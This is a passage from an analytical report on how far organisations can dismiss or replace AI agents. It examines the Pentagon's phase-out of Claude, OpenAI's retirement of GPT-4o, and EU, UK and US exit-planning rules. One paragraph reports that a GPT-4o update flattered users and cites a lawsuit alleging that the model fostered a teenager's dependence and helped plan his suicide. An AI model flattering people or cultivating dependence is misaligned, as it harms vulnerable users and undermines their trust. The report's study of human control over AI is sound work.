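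The purchasing case shows why that second recommendation matters. Suppose every order needs the agent and either of two managers. Each minimal coalition then consists of the agent and one manager, which satisfies a rule requiring a human in every coalition, yet nobody can order anything without the agent. To be able to dismiss the agent, the manufacturer needs at least one decisive coalition made up only of people, such as the two managers together. Those managers must also have the logins and know how to place an order, or they won't be able to buy anything without the agent in practice.

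A minimum human presence would not prevent the third kind of loss either, such as when an agent narrows 40 suppliers to two before a manager sees them.

### The comparison with electricity

Depending on electricity does not put the power company in charge of a hospital, or of a whole society, even though a society could not give electricity up. People do not have to be able to do the work by hand either, because the fallback can be another machine, such as a hospital's backup generator.

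Chong reports that stock trading fell 10% during ChatGPT outages, more than the 3–7% fall that earlier research found on the first full day of certain power cuts. This doesn't show that investors need ChatGPT more than electricity, because those power cuts affected only 0.5% of US electricity customers, while a major ChatGPT outage could affect its users everywhere.

AI is most like electricity when it carries out a fixed instruction, as the trading programs that kept working through the outages did. The comparison fails when AI makes choices, such as which supplier to buy bearings from. An agent with poor judgement can go on placing bad orders for years before anyone notices, whereas a power cut is obvious at once. A second agent may also share the first one's errors of judgement, which is not a risk when switching power companies.

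Kulveit and colleagues point to another difference between AI and earlier technologies, which made workers more productive or took over narrow tasks while people moved on to more complex work. Electricity could run a factory's machines, but people still had to decide what to make and whom to buy from, so they kept their leverage. AI can increasingly make those decisions too. How far AI resembles electricity therefore depends on which decisions people delegate. A manufacturer whose software reorders standard bolts could reasonably treat it like the power supply and keep a backup. If an agent also chooses the suppliers the firm will depend on next year, the manufacturer needs people who can still make that choice themselves.

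## Two removals of a model in use: Claude at the Pentagon and GPT-4o in ChatGPT

Outages and temporary bans show how people manage until a service comes back. There is less evidence about permanent removals, but in 2025 and 2026 two organisations removed models that many people still relied on. The US Department of Defense stopped using Anthropic's Claude models after a dispute about what it could use them for. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT despite protests from users who were attached to it. Both organisations had the power to order the removal from the start, but each took more than six months to complete it.

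### Claude's place in military systems

In November 2024, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and the data company Palantir announced that they would bring Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies on a system certified for classified information, according to Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract the following July. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks until early 2026.

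Military staff used Claude partly through Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Reuters reported in March 2026, in a story carried by Air Force Times, that Maven contained many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The BBC later reported that Claude helped sort satellite images and drone footage and helped analysts find possible targets, as summarised by 吳 (2026) in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*.

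Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. Claude sat on top of existing software and had no connection to weapons. Some developers had built agents on it to search large amounts of data, but the case is mainly about replacing a model rather than an agent. The Pentagon was the principal, and Anthropic provided the model. The Pentagon kept Palantir, which supplied much of the software around the model.

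### The dispute over usage limits

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Both details come from a later court opinion, which Bot Mutiny summarised in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

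The Pentagon argued that the law and the military should determine how the model is used, and that a private company's standards should not enter the chain of command. A senior official also raised a practical objection, telling Axios that the two prohibited categories had large grey areas (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). The official said it was unworkable to negotiate individual uses with Anthropic or to have Claude unexpectedly block an application.

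Anthropic argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, which could endanger American troops and civilians. Its objection to surveillance was based on a gap in the law. *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (Axios, 2026) explained that the Pentagon can already collect personal information, such as social media posts and gun permits, under rules that did not anticipate AI. A model that could combine and search all of it might make a lawful practice far more intrusive, so a promise to obey the law would not address Anthropic's concern.

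The terms mattered so much partly because the Pentagon had no substitute for Claude. If other approved models had been running on the classified networks, the Pentagon could have sent the disputed work to one of them. Because Claude was the only one, Anthropic's contract terms limited what the military could do with any model on those networks. In mid-February, the official who spoke to Axios said that it was possible to end the partnership but that doing so would require "an orderly replacement".

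### From the order to the last reported use

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and demanded that the company accept the Pentagon's terms by the 27th. Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for suppliers linked to hostile countries. In his post, quoted in Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), he also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He gave the company six months to hand its services over to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

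Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and the Pentagon announced two days later that it had taken effect, as Fortune (2026) reported. On 6 March, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, by 2 September.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth's announcement, and the US military used Claude in the war. On 17 March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off its Anthropic products. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that work to install another model was under way.

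Many staff did not want to stop using Claude. Officials and contractors told Reuters they considered it better than its rivals, and one contractor complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some staff delayed replacing Claude because they were still using it to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting that the two sides would settle before the deadline. Others complied because, as one official said, "no one wants to end their career over this". The same official said staff were now using Microsoft Excel to do by hand some of the tasks Claude used to do.

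Small contractors began to switch sooner. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that within days of the order, ten defence start-ups backed by one investment firm had reduced their use of Claude for military work and started to replace it. The investor who reported this did not say how long the replacement took.

By June, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems, as Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported. The Air Force's research laboratory told its contractors to remove all Anthropic products by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026).

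The department missed its own deadline. On 10 September, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that "about 90%" had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael also said that, regardless of the dispute, relying on a single model had been a mistake because that model might have fallen behind its competitors.

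On 5 October, the BBC reported that, according to a Pentagon official, the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, puts the delay past the 180-day limit at about two months, but the dates show it was 33 days. Genbeta notes that nobody has explained the delay.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin held that the Pentagon could stop using Claude but could not blacklist Anthropic for refusing its terms (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold Claude's exclusion from the military supply chain under a separate procurement law (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026; Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear that case (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks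 D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

### Conflicting accounts of Maven

Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources, mostly anonymous former officials and contractors, said Maven used Claude until shortly before the October statement. In their accounts of the BBC report, Genbeta dates the last use to late September and 吳 dates it to early October. If the sources are right, Maven was among the last systems to stop using Claude.

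Both accounts could be partly true. Palantir might have switched Maven's main workflows by the summer while Claude remained in less visible parts of the platform. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had a reason to report quick progress, while former officials and outside contractors may not have known about recent changes.

A log of every request to each model would settle the matter by showing when Maven last sent Claude a request. Without such a log, a principal can believe it has replaced a model when it has only made another available. The manufacturer could make the same mistake if it announced a new purchasing agent while a forgotten program kept sending orders through the old one.

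### The four questions applied to the Pentagon

The Pentagon could legally stop using Claude, and the ruling against the blacklist didn't change that. The change took 220 days, from Hegseth's announcement to the October statement. But the order allowed a phase-out, during which the military kept using Claude, so the case doesn't show what would have happened if the model had stopped working in March.

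The Pentagon also needed Anthropic to keep serving it. Hegseth assumed in his announcement that the company would, and Amodei said in early March that it would supply its models at nominal cost for as long as the transition required. The military would have been much worse off if Anthropic had cut off most access within days, as it had done to Windsurf.

Other models could do at least a large part of the work, since the Pentagon moved it to them, but how well they did it is less certain. Michael said that Maven users liked the newer ChatGPT models "a lot better" than Anthropic's and found Grok much faster than either. These are secondhand impressions from the official responsible for the change, and the Pentagon has published no comparison on real tasks. Michael also did not explain what the 90% measured. If it counted systems, the remaining 10% could have included the most heavily used ones.

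An official who uses GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, was less favourable, telling Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. Much of that gap came from the platform, which did not let staff build agents or connect the model to their email. Changing the model would not have removed those restrictions.

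Nobody has published the total cost of switching. The $200 million contract and the Maven-related contracts, potentially worth more than $1 billion, show the size of the business but not the cost of switching. The known costs include rebuilding parts of Maven, certifying new systems and lost staff time. Hegseth and Trump accepted these costs, but officials and contractors did most of the extra work, so the decision is weak evidence that the change was worthwhile for the department as a whole.

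The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's terms, so switching providers would help only if the new one didn't set similar terms. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting and at first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility. After a public and internal backlash, it added limits on surveillance like those Anthropic had wanted, according to Scientific American. The Pentagon may therefore have left Anthropic over two restrictions and then met one of them again at OpenAI. Having several providers reduces that risk unless they all adopt the same limit.

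### Why a swap of minutes took months

The estimates of how long the change would take differ widely because they describe different parts of it.

| Part of the change | Reported time | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Technical swap | Minutes | Installing another model in place of Claude |
| Recertification | Months, or 12–18 months | Security reviews before the new system handles classified work |
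| Rebuilding | No estimate | Rewriting Maven's workflows and the agents staff had made |
| Retraining | "Much longer" than the swap | Learning what the new model does badly |

The longest recertification figure came from Joe Saunders, chief executive of the security contractor RunSafe Security, who was describing the replacement of an existing system. The whole migration took a little over seven months, so the Pentagon must have approved many of the replacements faster than that. It might have shortened the reviews or given them priority. If it shortened them, the migration would also have added security risk, which would not appear in the budget.

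The Pentagon could have completed most of the recertification before the dispute began. If it had approved a second model in 2025, it could have sent some of the disputed work to that model in February 2026 while staff rebuilt the rest. Michael's plan to keep several models could make this possible next time. The plan would reduce retraining less, because staff learn a model's weaknesses by using it. The Pentagon would have to give the standby model some real work to keep that knowledge current.

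Retraining also affects how many errors people catch. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, expects the risk of it to be slightly higher just after a change. Staff who have learned to look for Claude's mistakes may check the wrong parts of its successor's answers. Those who had built the most elaborate workflows around Claude would be most at risk. The replacement could therefore cause more harm than Claude in its first months, even if it is just as accurate.

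### Whether the exit was real

The simplest argument that the Pentagon had a credible exit is that it replaced Claude during a war, when Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on its classified networks. Other providers now have good reason to believe that it would replace them too, much as the dismissal of the air traffic controllers was a warning to other employees.

The missed deadline supports a less favourable reading. The president and the defence secretary had both ordered the removal, and staff feared for their careers if they refused. If a principal with that much formal authority couldn't complete the removal in 180 days, an ordinary firm's one-day cancellation clause may mean very little.

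However, the manufacturer might switch faster than the Pentagon did, because it has no classified networks to certify and is not fighting a war. Some of the Pentagon's delay also came from staff who could have switched sooner but expected a settlement. That delay reflected a limit on Hegseth's authority over his own department, and a better substitute would not have removed it. It should still count in the measured switching time, because any large principal acts through its staff.

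The two readings are compatible if they refer to different timescales. The Pentagon could phase out Claude in about seven months if the model kept working in the meantime. Stanley's statement suggests that removing it within a few weeks would have meant giving up tools the Pentagon was using in combat. The Pentagon therefore depended until October on a provider whose terms it had already rejected.

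The Pentagon's threat was also stronger than an ordinary customer's. Anthropic stood to lose a contract and also faced an order barring military contractors from doing business with it. Judge Lin treated the cancellation and the order as different acts, and only the cancellation resembles dismissal. OpenAI's quick agreement to the Pentagon's terms is therefore poor evidence of what a provider would concede to a manufacturer that could only cancel its contract.

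### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT's menu without warning. Many users complained that the new model was colder than GPT-4o or worse at creative writing, and some described the loss as a bereavement. They campaigned under the name #Keep4o. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised within about a day to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and it was back in their menu within a week.

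Altman acknowledged that some people felt a stronger attachment to particular AI models than to earlier kinds of technology. He said that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on in their work had been a mistake, and promised plenty of notice before any future removal of GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. It did so on schedule, 190 days after the first attempt. Developers could still reach GPT-4o through their own software for the time being.

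OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so that was at most about 800,000 people, and probably fewer, since not everyone uses ChatGPT daily. The percentage understates how popular the model was among people who could choose it, because free users had lost access in August. If one user in 20 paid for ChatGPT, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who paid. Subscribers also had to select GPT-4o themselves, because it was no longer the default.

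*"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from the protest. Some people had built GPT-4o into their work, while others saw it as a companion. Lai found that the loss of choice helped turn individual complaints into a collective demand for rights. The posts came from people who chose to protest in public, so they can show why those people objected but not how many users felt the same.

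Users had reacted similarly to a smaller change in 2023, when the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, removed erotic role-play. In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues found that users who felt their companion had become someone else were more likely to mourn the old one and to value the new version less. A provider can keep the name, the account and the past conversations and still not offer a substitute these users would accept.

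### Who was the principal?

GPT-4o's users gave it tasks and could stop using it at any time by choosing another model or closing their accounts. By the replaceability test, most of them had plenty of authority over it, but they could not keep it when OpenAI decided to remove it from ChatGPT.

The test measures whether a principal can remove an agent, but the protesters wanted to keep GPT-4o. Control over an agent also includes some ability to keep one that works well. Because GPT-4o's weights were closed, users could switch to a different assistant but could not get GPT-4o elsewhere.

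OpenAI was GPT-4o's provider, but it also claimed authority over the model and wanted to retire it, so from its side the case looks more like the Pentagon's. Despite having full legal control and a substitute ready, OpenAI reversed its decision within days because its customers objected. It succeeded six months later, after most of them had switched to newer models. OpenAI said the complaints had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and the settings that let users make ChatGPT warmer. Better substitutes probably made the second attempt easier, though six months of using the new default may have had as much effect.

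A government that wanted to withdraw a model it considered dangerous might face a harder version of this problem. The model's users could object as voters, and their attachment could delay the removal even if good substitutes existed. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. That would be about 1.2 million people, enough for a large campaign. However, the estimate covers all of ChatGPT's models, and people attached to a chatbot may not be willing to protest.

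### Attachment as a cost and as a preference

The tolerance formula used for the manufacturer counts a loss during the transition separately from a lasting loss. Suppose a subscriber would pay 20 a month to keep GPT-4o. If that preference fades after three months with the successor, the loss is 60, which is a switching cost. If the subscriber still prefers GPT-4o after two years, the loss is 480, and the successor is a worse substitute for that person.

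These are hard to tell apart when a model is withdrawn, because both produce the same complaint. A provider could offer the old model again after several months and see who returns to it. OpenAI's figure of 0.1% suggests that few users were still choosing GPT-4o by January, but it is not a clean test, because free users had no choice and people often keep a default without comparing it with anything.

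In March, Pentagon staff described Claude as the best model available, but in September Michael said that users preferred its replacements. If both reports are accurate, some of the earlier reluctance may have come from the difficulty of switching, which eased with practice. The newer ChatGPT models may also have been better than the ones available in March. Staff who still preferred Claude might have hesitated to tell Michael, an under secretary.

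An adult who likes how a model talks and isn't harmed by it needs no further justification for that preference, just as someone may keep an old car for sentimental reasons. Calling this attachment a switching cost can make it sound like an error to overcome. A temporary loss also matters to the person who bears it. A provider should weigh both the attachment and the temporary loss when deciding whether to retire a model and how much notice to give.

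Cases are harder when the model's own behaviour produced the attachment. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that month, sued the company in August. They allege that GPT-4o encouraged their son's dependence on it and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility. If a model keeps people attached by telling them what they want to hear, they want to keep it partly because of the fault that would justify removing it.

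A principal then has to consider more than whether users are satisfied. The purchasing managers might grow fond of an agent that praises their judgement in every report, and sincerely resist replacing it. The firm could ask them what they would lose and check whether the answer concerns the work. If a manager says the new agent hides the delivery dates, that is a defect in the replacement. Missing the compliments does not point to a defect, though the firm may still want to make the change gently.

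A company can also respect users' attachment to a model without letting them veto its removal. OpenAI could have given more than 15 days' notice and helped people move their prompts and custom settings, without promising to run GPT-4o forever. People who had come to treat it as a companion might have needed human support as well as help moving their data. These measures make removal less harmful to users, which makes it easier for whoever holds authority over a model to remove it.

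### How far the two cases generalise

Both removals replaced one AI model with others, so neither is evidence that people could take back the work. The Pentagon's use of Excel comes closest, but Reuters attributes it to one official and doesn't report how much work staff did that way. Neither model had been in use for ten years. Claude had been on classified networks for less than two years when the Pentagon ordered its removal, so many staff would have remembered how they worked before it.

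Neither organisation published a full account of costs, errors or lost work. The removal times are better established, but they reflect war, litigation and hope of a settlement as well as technical obstacles. The two cases show that an embedded model can be removed and that a formal right to remove it isn't always enough to do so quickly, but they can't provide a typical switching time for AI agents.

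The two removals are also unusual because people heard about them. The Pentagon's dispute became a national controversy, and some GPT-4o users campaigned for the model. Firms probably change models every week without anyone outside noticing, which would make replacement look harder in the news than it usually is. Outsiders also wouldn't hear about a firm that considered removing an agent but decided it couldn't manage without it.

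## What regulators require and record about replacing a provider

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to grade how hard their most important technology providers would be to replace, and to report this to their supervisors. The law is meant to keep financial services running when technology fails and does not address authority over AI agents, but the grades are probably the closest thing to an official measurement of replaceability.

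### The duty to be able to leave

Article 28 of DORA requires a firm to have an exit strategy for every technology service that supports a critical or important function. A function is critical or important if its failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, services or legal compliance. The firm must be able to leave the provider without disrupting its business or giving clients a worse service. It must also identify alternatives, plan how to move its data to another provider or back in-house, and test the plan.

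If the manufacturer in the purchasing example were a bank, its one-day cancellation clause would not be enough. The bank would also have to show who could place the orders after it cancelled.

Contracts for critical functions must include a transition period in which the provider keeps working while the customer moves to a replacement. Anthropic cut off Windsurf within days, and a provider that did the same to a bank after agreeing to a transition period would break its contract. The clause is less useful if the provider has gone bankrupt and can no longer pay for its computers.

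The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, has published expectations for cloud services. According to a summary by the consultancy iason, these include exit plans that are "feasible, tested, and aligned with contractual terms".

### One row of the register

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) sets out the columns of the register that firms must keep. Suppose a bank classes lending as a critical function and uses an AI agent to collect and check the documents for loan applications and propose a decision. The bank's row for the agent might look like this, with invented entries and some of the official wording shortened.

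| Column | Permitted answers | The bank's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutability of the provider | "Not substitutable"; "Highly complex substitutability"; "Medium complexity in terms of substitutability"; "Easily substitutable" | "Highly complex substitutability" |
| Reason, if one of the two hardest grades applies | Lack of real alternatives; difficulty of migrating or reintegrating; both | Difficulty of migrating or reintegrating |
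| Date of the last audit | A date, or 9999-12-31 if there has been none | 9999-12-31 |
| Existence of an exit plan | Yes; No | Yes |
| Possibility of bringing the service back in-house | Easy; Difficult; Highly complex | Difficult |
| Impact of discontinuing the service | Low; Medium; High; Assessment not performed | High |
| Alternative providers identified | Yes; No; Assessment not performed | Yes |

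The row covers two of the three exits, moving to another provider and bringing the work back into the firm, though naming the alternative provider is optional. It has no column for how long either exit would take, what it would cost or whether anyone has tested the exit plan. The same "Yes" could therefore describe a plan that staff rehearsed last month or a two-page document that nobody has opened since the contract began.

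Other parts of the register do give figures for how much notice each side must give and how many hours the firm allows itself to restore each function after a disruption. If the bank wants lending back within 48 hours and its provider can leave on 30 days' notice, a supervisor can see the deadline for getting a substitute started, but not how long that would take.

The bank may also have bought its agent from a software company that uses an OpenAI model. If an outage of the model would interrupt lending, the bank must list OpenAI as a subcontractor. But the substitutability grade normally applies to the company that signed the contract with the bank. If five software companies sold equally good agents built on the same model, the bank could truthfully mark its provider "Easily substitutable" and still have no way to avoid a fault in the model.

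A supervisor could find this common dependence by combining the register's entries, if the firms know who their suppliers' suppliers are. Liber (2026) warns in *Securing NIS2, DORA compliance in the cloud supply chain* that customers of online software often have a limited view of a provider's dependencies. The register's list of service types also had no category for AI when the Commission adopted it. The loan agent would probably be listed as software as a service, like the bank's payroll program, so supervisors could not count AI agents from that column alone.

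### What banks have reported

The most informative published results come from registers that banks kept before DORA applied. The ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) covers the position at the end of 2023, and the ECB (2025) gives a fuller breakdown of how banks graded their critical contracts with outside providers.

| How hard to substitute | End of 2022 | End of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
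| Easy | 20.3% | 17.7% |
| Difficult | 67.2% | 73.7% |
| Impossible | 12.5% | 8.6% |

The share of critical outside work that was difficult or impossible to substitute rose from about 80% to 82%. Banks said that 95% of that 82% would also be difficult or impossible to bring back in-house. That works out to about 78% of critical outside work that banks could not easily hand to another provider or take back. Banks graded a third of the "impossible" contracts, about 3% of the total, as impossible to bring back too, so by their own account the right to cancel those contracts is nominal.

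The ECB describes these figures as shares of critical functions, but its chart labels them as shares of the budget, so a few very large contracts may count heavily. The figures also mostly predate AI agents. They are useful here mainly as a baseline, because banks already found most of their critical suppliers hard to leave when those suppliers ran data centres and payment systems.

The grades are hard to interpret because they don't correspond to fixed lengths of time. Under DORA, firms define the grades themselves in a separate table of the register, so one bank might call a provider easy to substitute if the change takes less than a year, and another only if it takes less than a week. Banks also know that their supervisor will read the answers. A bank that answers "impossible" may be asked why it signed the contract, and one that answers "easy" may be asked to prove it. This may be part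 of the reason nearly three-quarters of the answers fell in between.

Many registers have also had basic errors. In 2024, the three European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets ran a trial collection of DORA registers. Only 6.5% of the roughly 1,000 registers passed all 116 data-quality checks, although half of the rest failed fewer than five. The checks covered problems such as missing entries and mismatched codes, so a register could pass all of them and still be badly wrong about how hard it would be to leave a provider.

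### Which providers count as critical

The authorities also use the registers to decide which technology companies to oversee directly. DORA has four criteria for calling a provider critical: how much damage its failure would do to the financial system, how important its customers are, how much they rely on it for critical functions, and how hard it is to replace. The last criterion covers a lack of real alternatives and the difficulty of moving data and work, the same two reasons listed in the register. A firm's grade for one provider can therefore help bring that provider under EU oversight.

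Banco de España's *Supervision of critical ICT third-party providers* describes the first round of designations. The authorities collected registers in April and May 2025, and on 18 November they published a list of 19 critical providers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Bloomberg, SAP and Deutsche Telekom. They did not publish the substitutability grades behind the list.

On the day the list came out, a failure at the internet company Cloudflare, which was not on it, took ChatGPT and many other services offline. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) noted that some companies left off the list could arguably have met the criteria, and suggested that the authorities might watch companies further down the supply chain through the designated providers' subcontracting.

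OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list either as of early December 2026, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). At a conference in Paris on 2 December, officials said that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria later, but gave no timetable. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining. Providers can apply voluntarily for designation, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*.

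The framework partly covers AI models, because the three large cloud companies on the list host many of them and Google develops its own. If a bank uses Claude through Amazon, the authorities directly oversee the host but not the model's developer.

Overseers can inspect a critical provider and recommend changes. If the provider ignores them, national authorities can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend the service or end their contracts. Replaceability therefore matters to the regulator too, because a provider would have little reason to fear such an order if most banks could not leave it without closing their lending departments. Risk managers have also questioned how much control the authorities will have over American cloud companies (Clancy and Pielichata, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, 2026).

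### Planned and stressed exit in the UK

The register has a single grade for substitutability, regardless of how much time the bank would have to leave the provider. By contrast, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, distinguishes between two kinds of exit. Its 2021 statement on outsourcing requires exit plans for important contracts to cover both a planned exit, made for commercial, performance or strategic reasons, and a "stressed exit", for example after the provider fails or becomes insolvent.

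Suppose the bank becomes unhappy with its loan agent's decisions. In a planned exit, it can run a second agent alongside the first for six months, compare their decisions and retrain its staff before it cancels the first. In a stressed exit, the agent might stop working on a Friday when customers expect answers on Monday. The bank might then pause new applications and have its remaining loan officers deal only with applicants who are about to complete a house purchase.

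For a stressed exit, the PRA focuses on whether the important service continues and has no preferred method. It suggests that firms consider temporary measures, such as an arrangement to keep using the technology for a while after the contract ends. For an AI agent, a temporary measure could be running a weaker open-weight model on the bank's own computers. UK firms also set an impact tolerance, which is the most disruption to an important service that they consider tolerable. Comparing that limit with the time a substitute needs would answer the third question of the replaceability test fairly directly.

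A successful planned exit is little evidence that a stressed one would succeed. The Pentagon's removal of Claude was a planned exit in this sense, since the model kept working during most of the change. Conversely, a bank might survive a sudden outage by pausing new loans for a week but have no way to replace the agent permanently, because pausing loans for a year would ruin the business.

UK regulators also put some of the duty on suppliers. A company that the Treasury designates as a critical third party must have arrangements for ending its services in an orderly way and returning customers' assets. The Treasury designated five more companies in November 2026, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026).

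### Switching rights under the EU Data Act

DORA applies to financial firms, so it doesn't help the manufacturer. The EU Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, gives customers in any industry a right to switch between "data processing services", a term that covers cloud computing and much online software. Providers can require at most two months' notice of a switch. They then normally have 30 days to complete their part of it, or up to seven months if they can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer can extend this period once, and the provider must keep the service running throughout.

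The Act also phases out switching charges, including fees for transferring the customer's data out. Providers may charge no more than the switch costs them until 12 January 2027, and nothing after that. They can still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early.

Abolishing the old provider's charges for moving data probably helps less than it appears to. In the original purchasing example, the manufacturer faced one-off costs of 600,000 and a tolerance threshold of 70,000 a month. If 30,000 of those costs were charges for moving data, abolishing them would lower the threshold to 68,750. The law removes only what the old provider bills for switching, and most of the cost in this case comes from integration, retraining and a slow transition.

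The Act has no separate category for AI agents. An agent that a provider sells as online software probably counts as a data processing service, while a model that the manufacturer runs on its own computers does not. Customers can export data that they put into the service or generated by using it, but the provider can withhold material protected as its own intellectual property or trade secrets. The manufacturer should therefore be able to export its messages and order history. It is less certain that it can export the agent's memory, because a provider might argue that the way its runtime summarises and arranges past events is a trade secret.

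Even if an agent's memory can be exported, it may be of little use to another agent. Providers of basic computing infrastructure, such as rented servers and storage, must help the customer reach an equivalent level of function at the new provider. Software providers mainly have to offer open interfaces and export data in a common machine-readable format, which doesn't ensure that a successor can interpret the data.

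The Act also has weaker rules for services built mostly to one customer's specifications. Their providers must still offer open interfaces, but they do not have to drop switching charges or meet common interoperability standards. Customers of heavily customised agents, which are likely to be among the hardest to replace, therefore have less protection than customers of standard ones. The Commission's Digital Omnibus package, proposed in November 2025, would have relieved providers of most switching duties for customised software under contracts signed by 12 September 2025, and made similar allowances for smaller providers. The Commission's reason was the cost of renegotiating old contracts, but customers had the least opportunity to ask for exit terms in those contracts.

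### US rules for federal purchases

Memorandum M-25-22, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, tells US federal agencies to protect themselves against dependence on one vendor when they buy AI. The protections include terms that let an agency move its data and models, require the vendor to pass on knowledge, and make prices clear. The knowledge-transfer requirement is particularly useful because exported records may leave out some of that knowledge.

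The memorandum does not cover AI that agencies buy for national security systems. The classified networks where the Pentagon relied on a single model were therefore outside the main federal policy on AI lock-in.

A July 2025 executive order set political neutrality and accuracy requirements for language models that agencies buy. It also directed agencies to make vendors pay for decommissioning a model if they lose the contract for failing to comply. This clause makes dismissal cheaper for the agency and more expensive for the provider, but the agency must still pay to set up a replacement. A manufacturer could ask for a similar term covering poor purchasing decisions, though few providers would offer one to a small customer.

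In August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each agreed to offer their products to federal agencies for about a dollar or less per agency. At that price an agency could try all three and keep a second provider ready. It could also let its staff build their work around the first product they tried, and learn what that product costs only after the promotion ends. The memorandum's protections are most valuable before the agency comes to depend on a product, while the vendor still wants the contract.

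### Whether the written plans would work

Neither a rule that gives a firm a duty nor a register of what the firm reports about that duty establishes that a bank could replace its loan agent. The missing evidence is a comparison of written exit plans with what happened when firms tried to leave, and supervisors have published very little of this.

In *Upgrading banks' capacity to deal with digital risks*, ECB supervisor Tuominen (2026) wrote that some banks were behind on renegotiating provider contracts and planning for business continuity. The ECB intended to check their progress through on-site inspections. Tuominen did not say how many banks were behind or whether inspectors had found exit plans that would fail. Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l'IA* reported that in November 2026 the ECB also advised financial firms to map their dependence on AI and cloud providers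 and arrange fallbacks across several providers.

Records can also make a provider look harder to replace than it is. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* points out that a firm may have a sound way to leave but fail to demonstrate it because the codes linking its contracts, providers and functions no longer match. A poor register entry is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that the firm can't leave.

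Supervisors could test the grades without running drills. The registers record when and why contracts end, so supervisors could find firms that changed provider and ask how long it took. If the changes that firms had graded as easy took a median of 14 months, the grade would mean very little. This check would miss the firms that never tried to leave, which are probably the most dependent.

Plans that look sound individually can also fail together if many banks name the same substitute for the same AI provider. A supervisor could detect this by counting how often each substitute appears, but the count is incomplete because the column for naming the substitute is optional.

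### Whether exit planning is worth its cost

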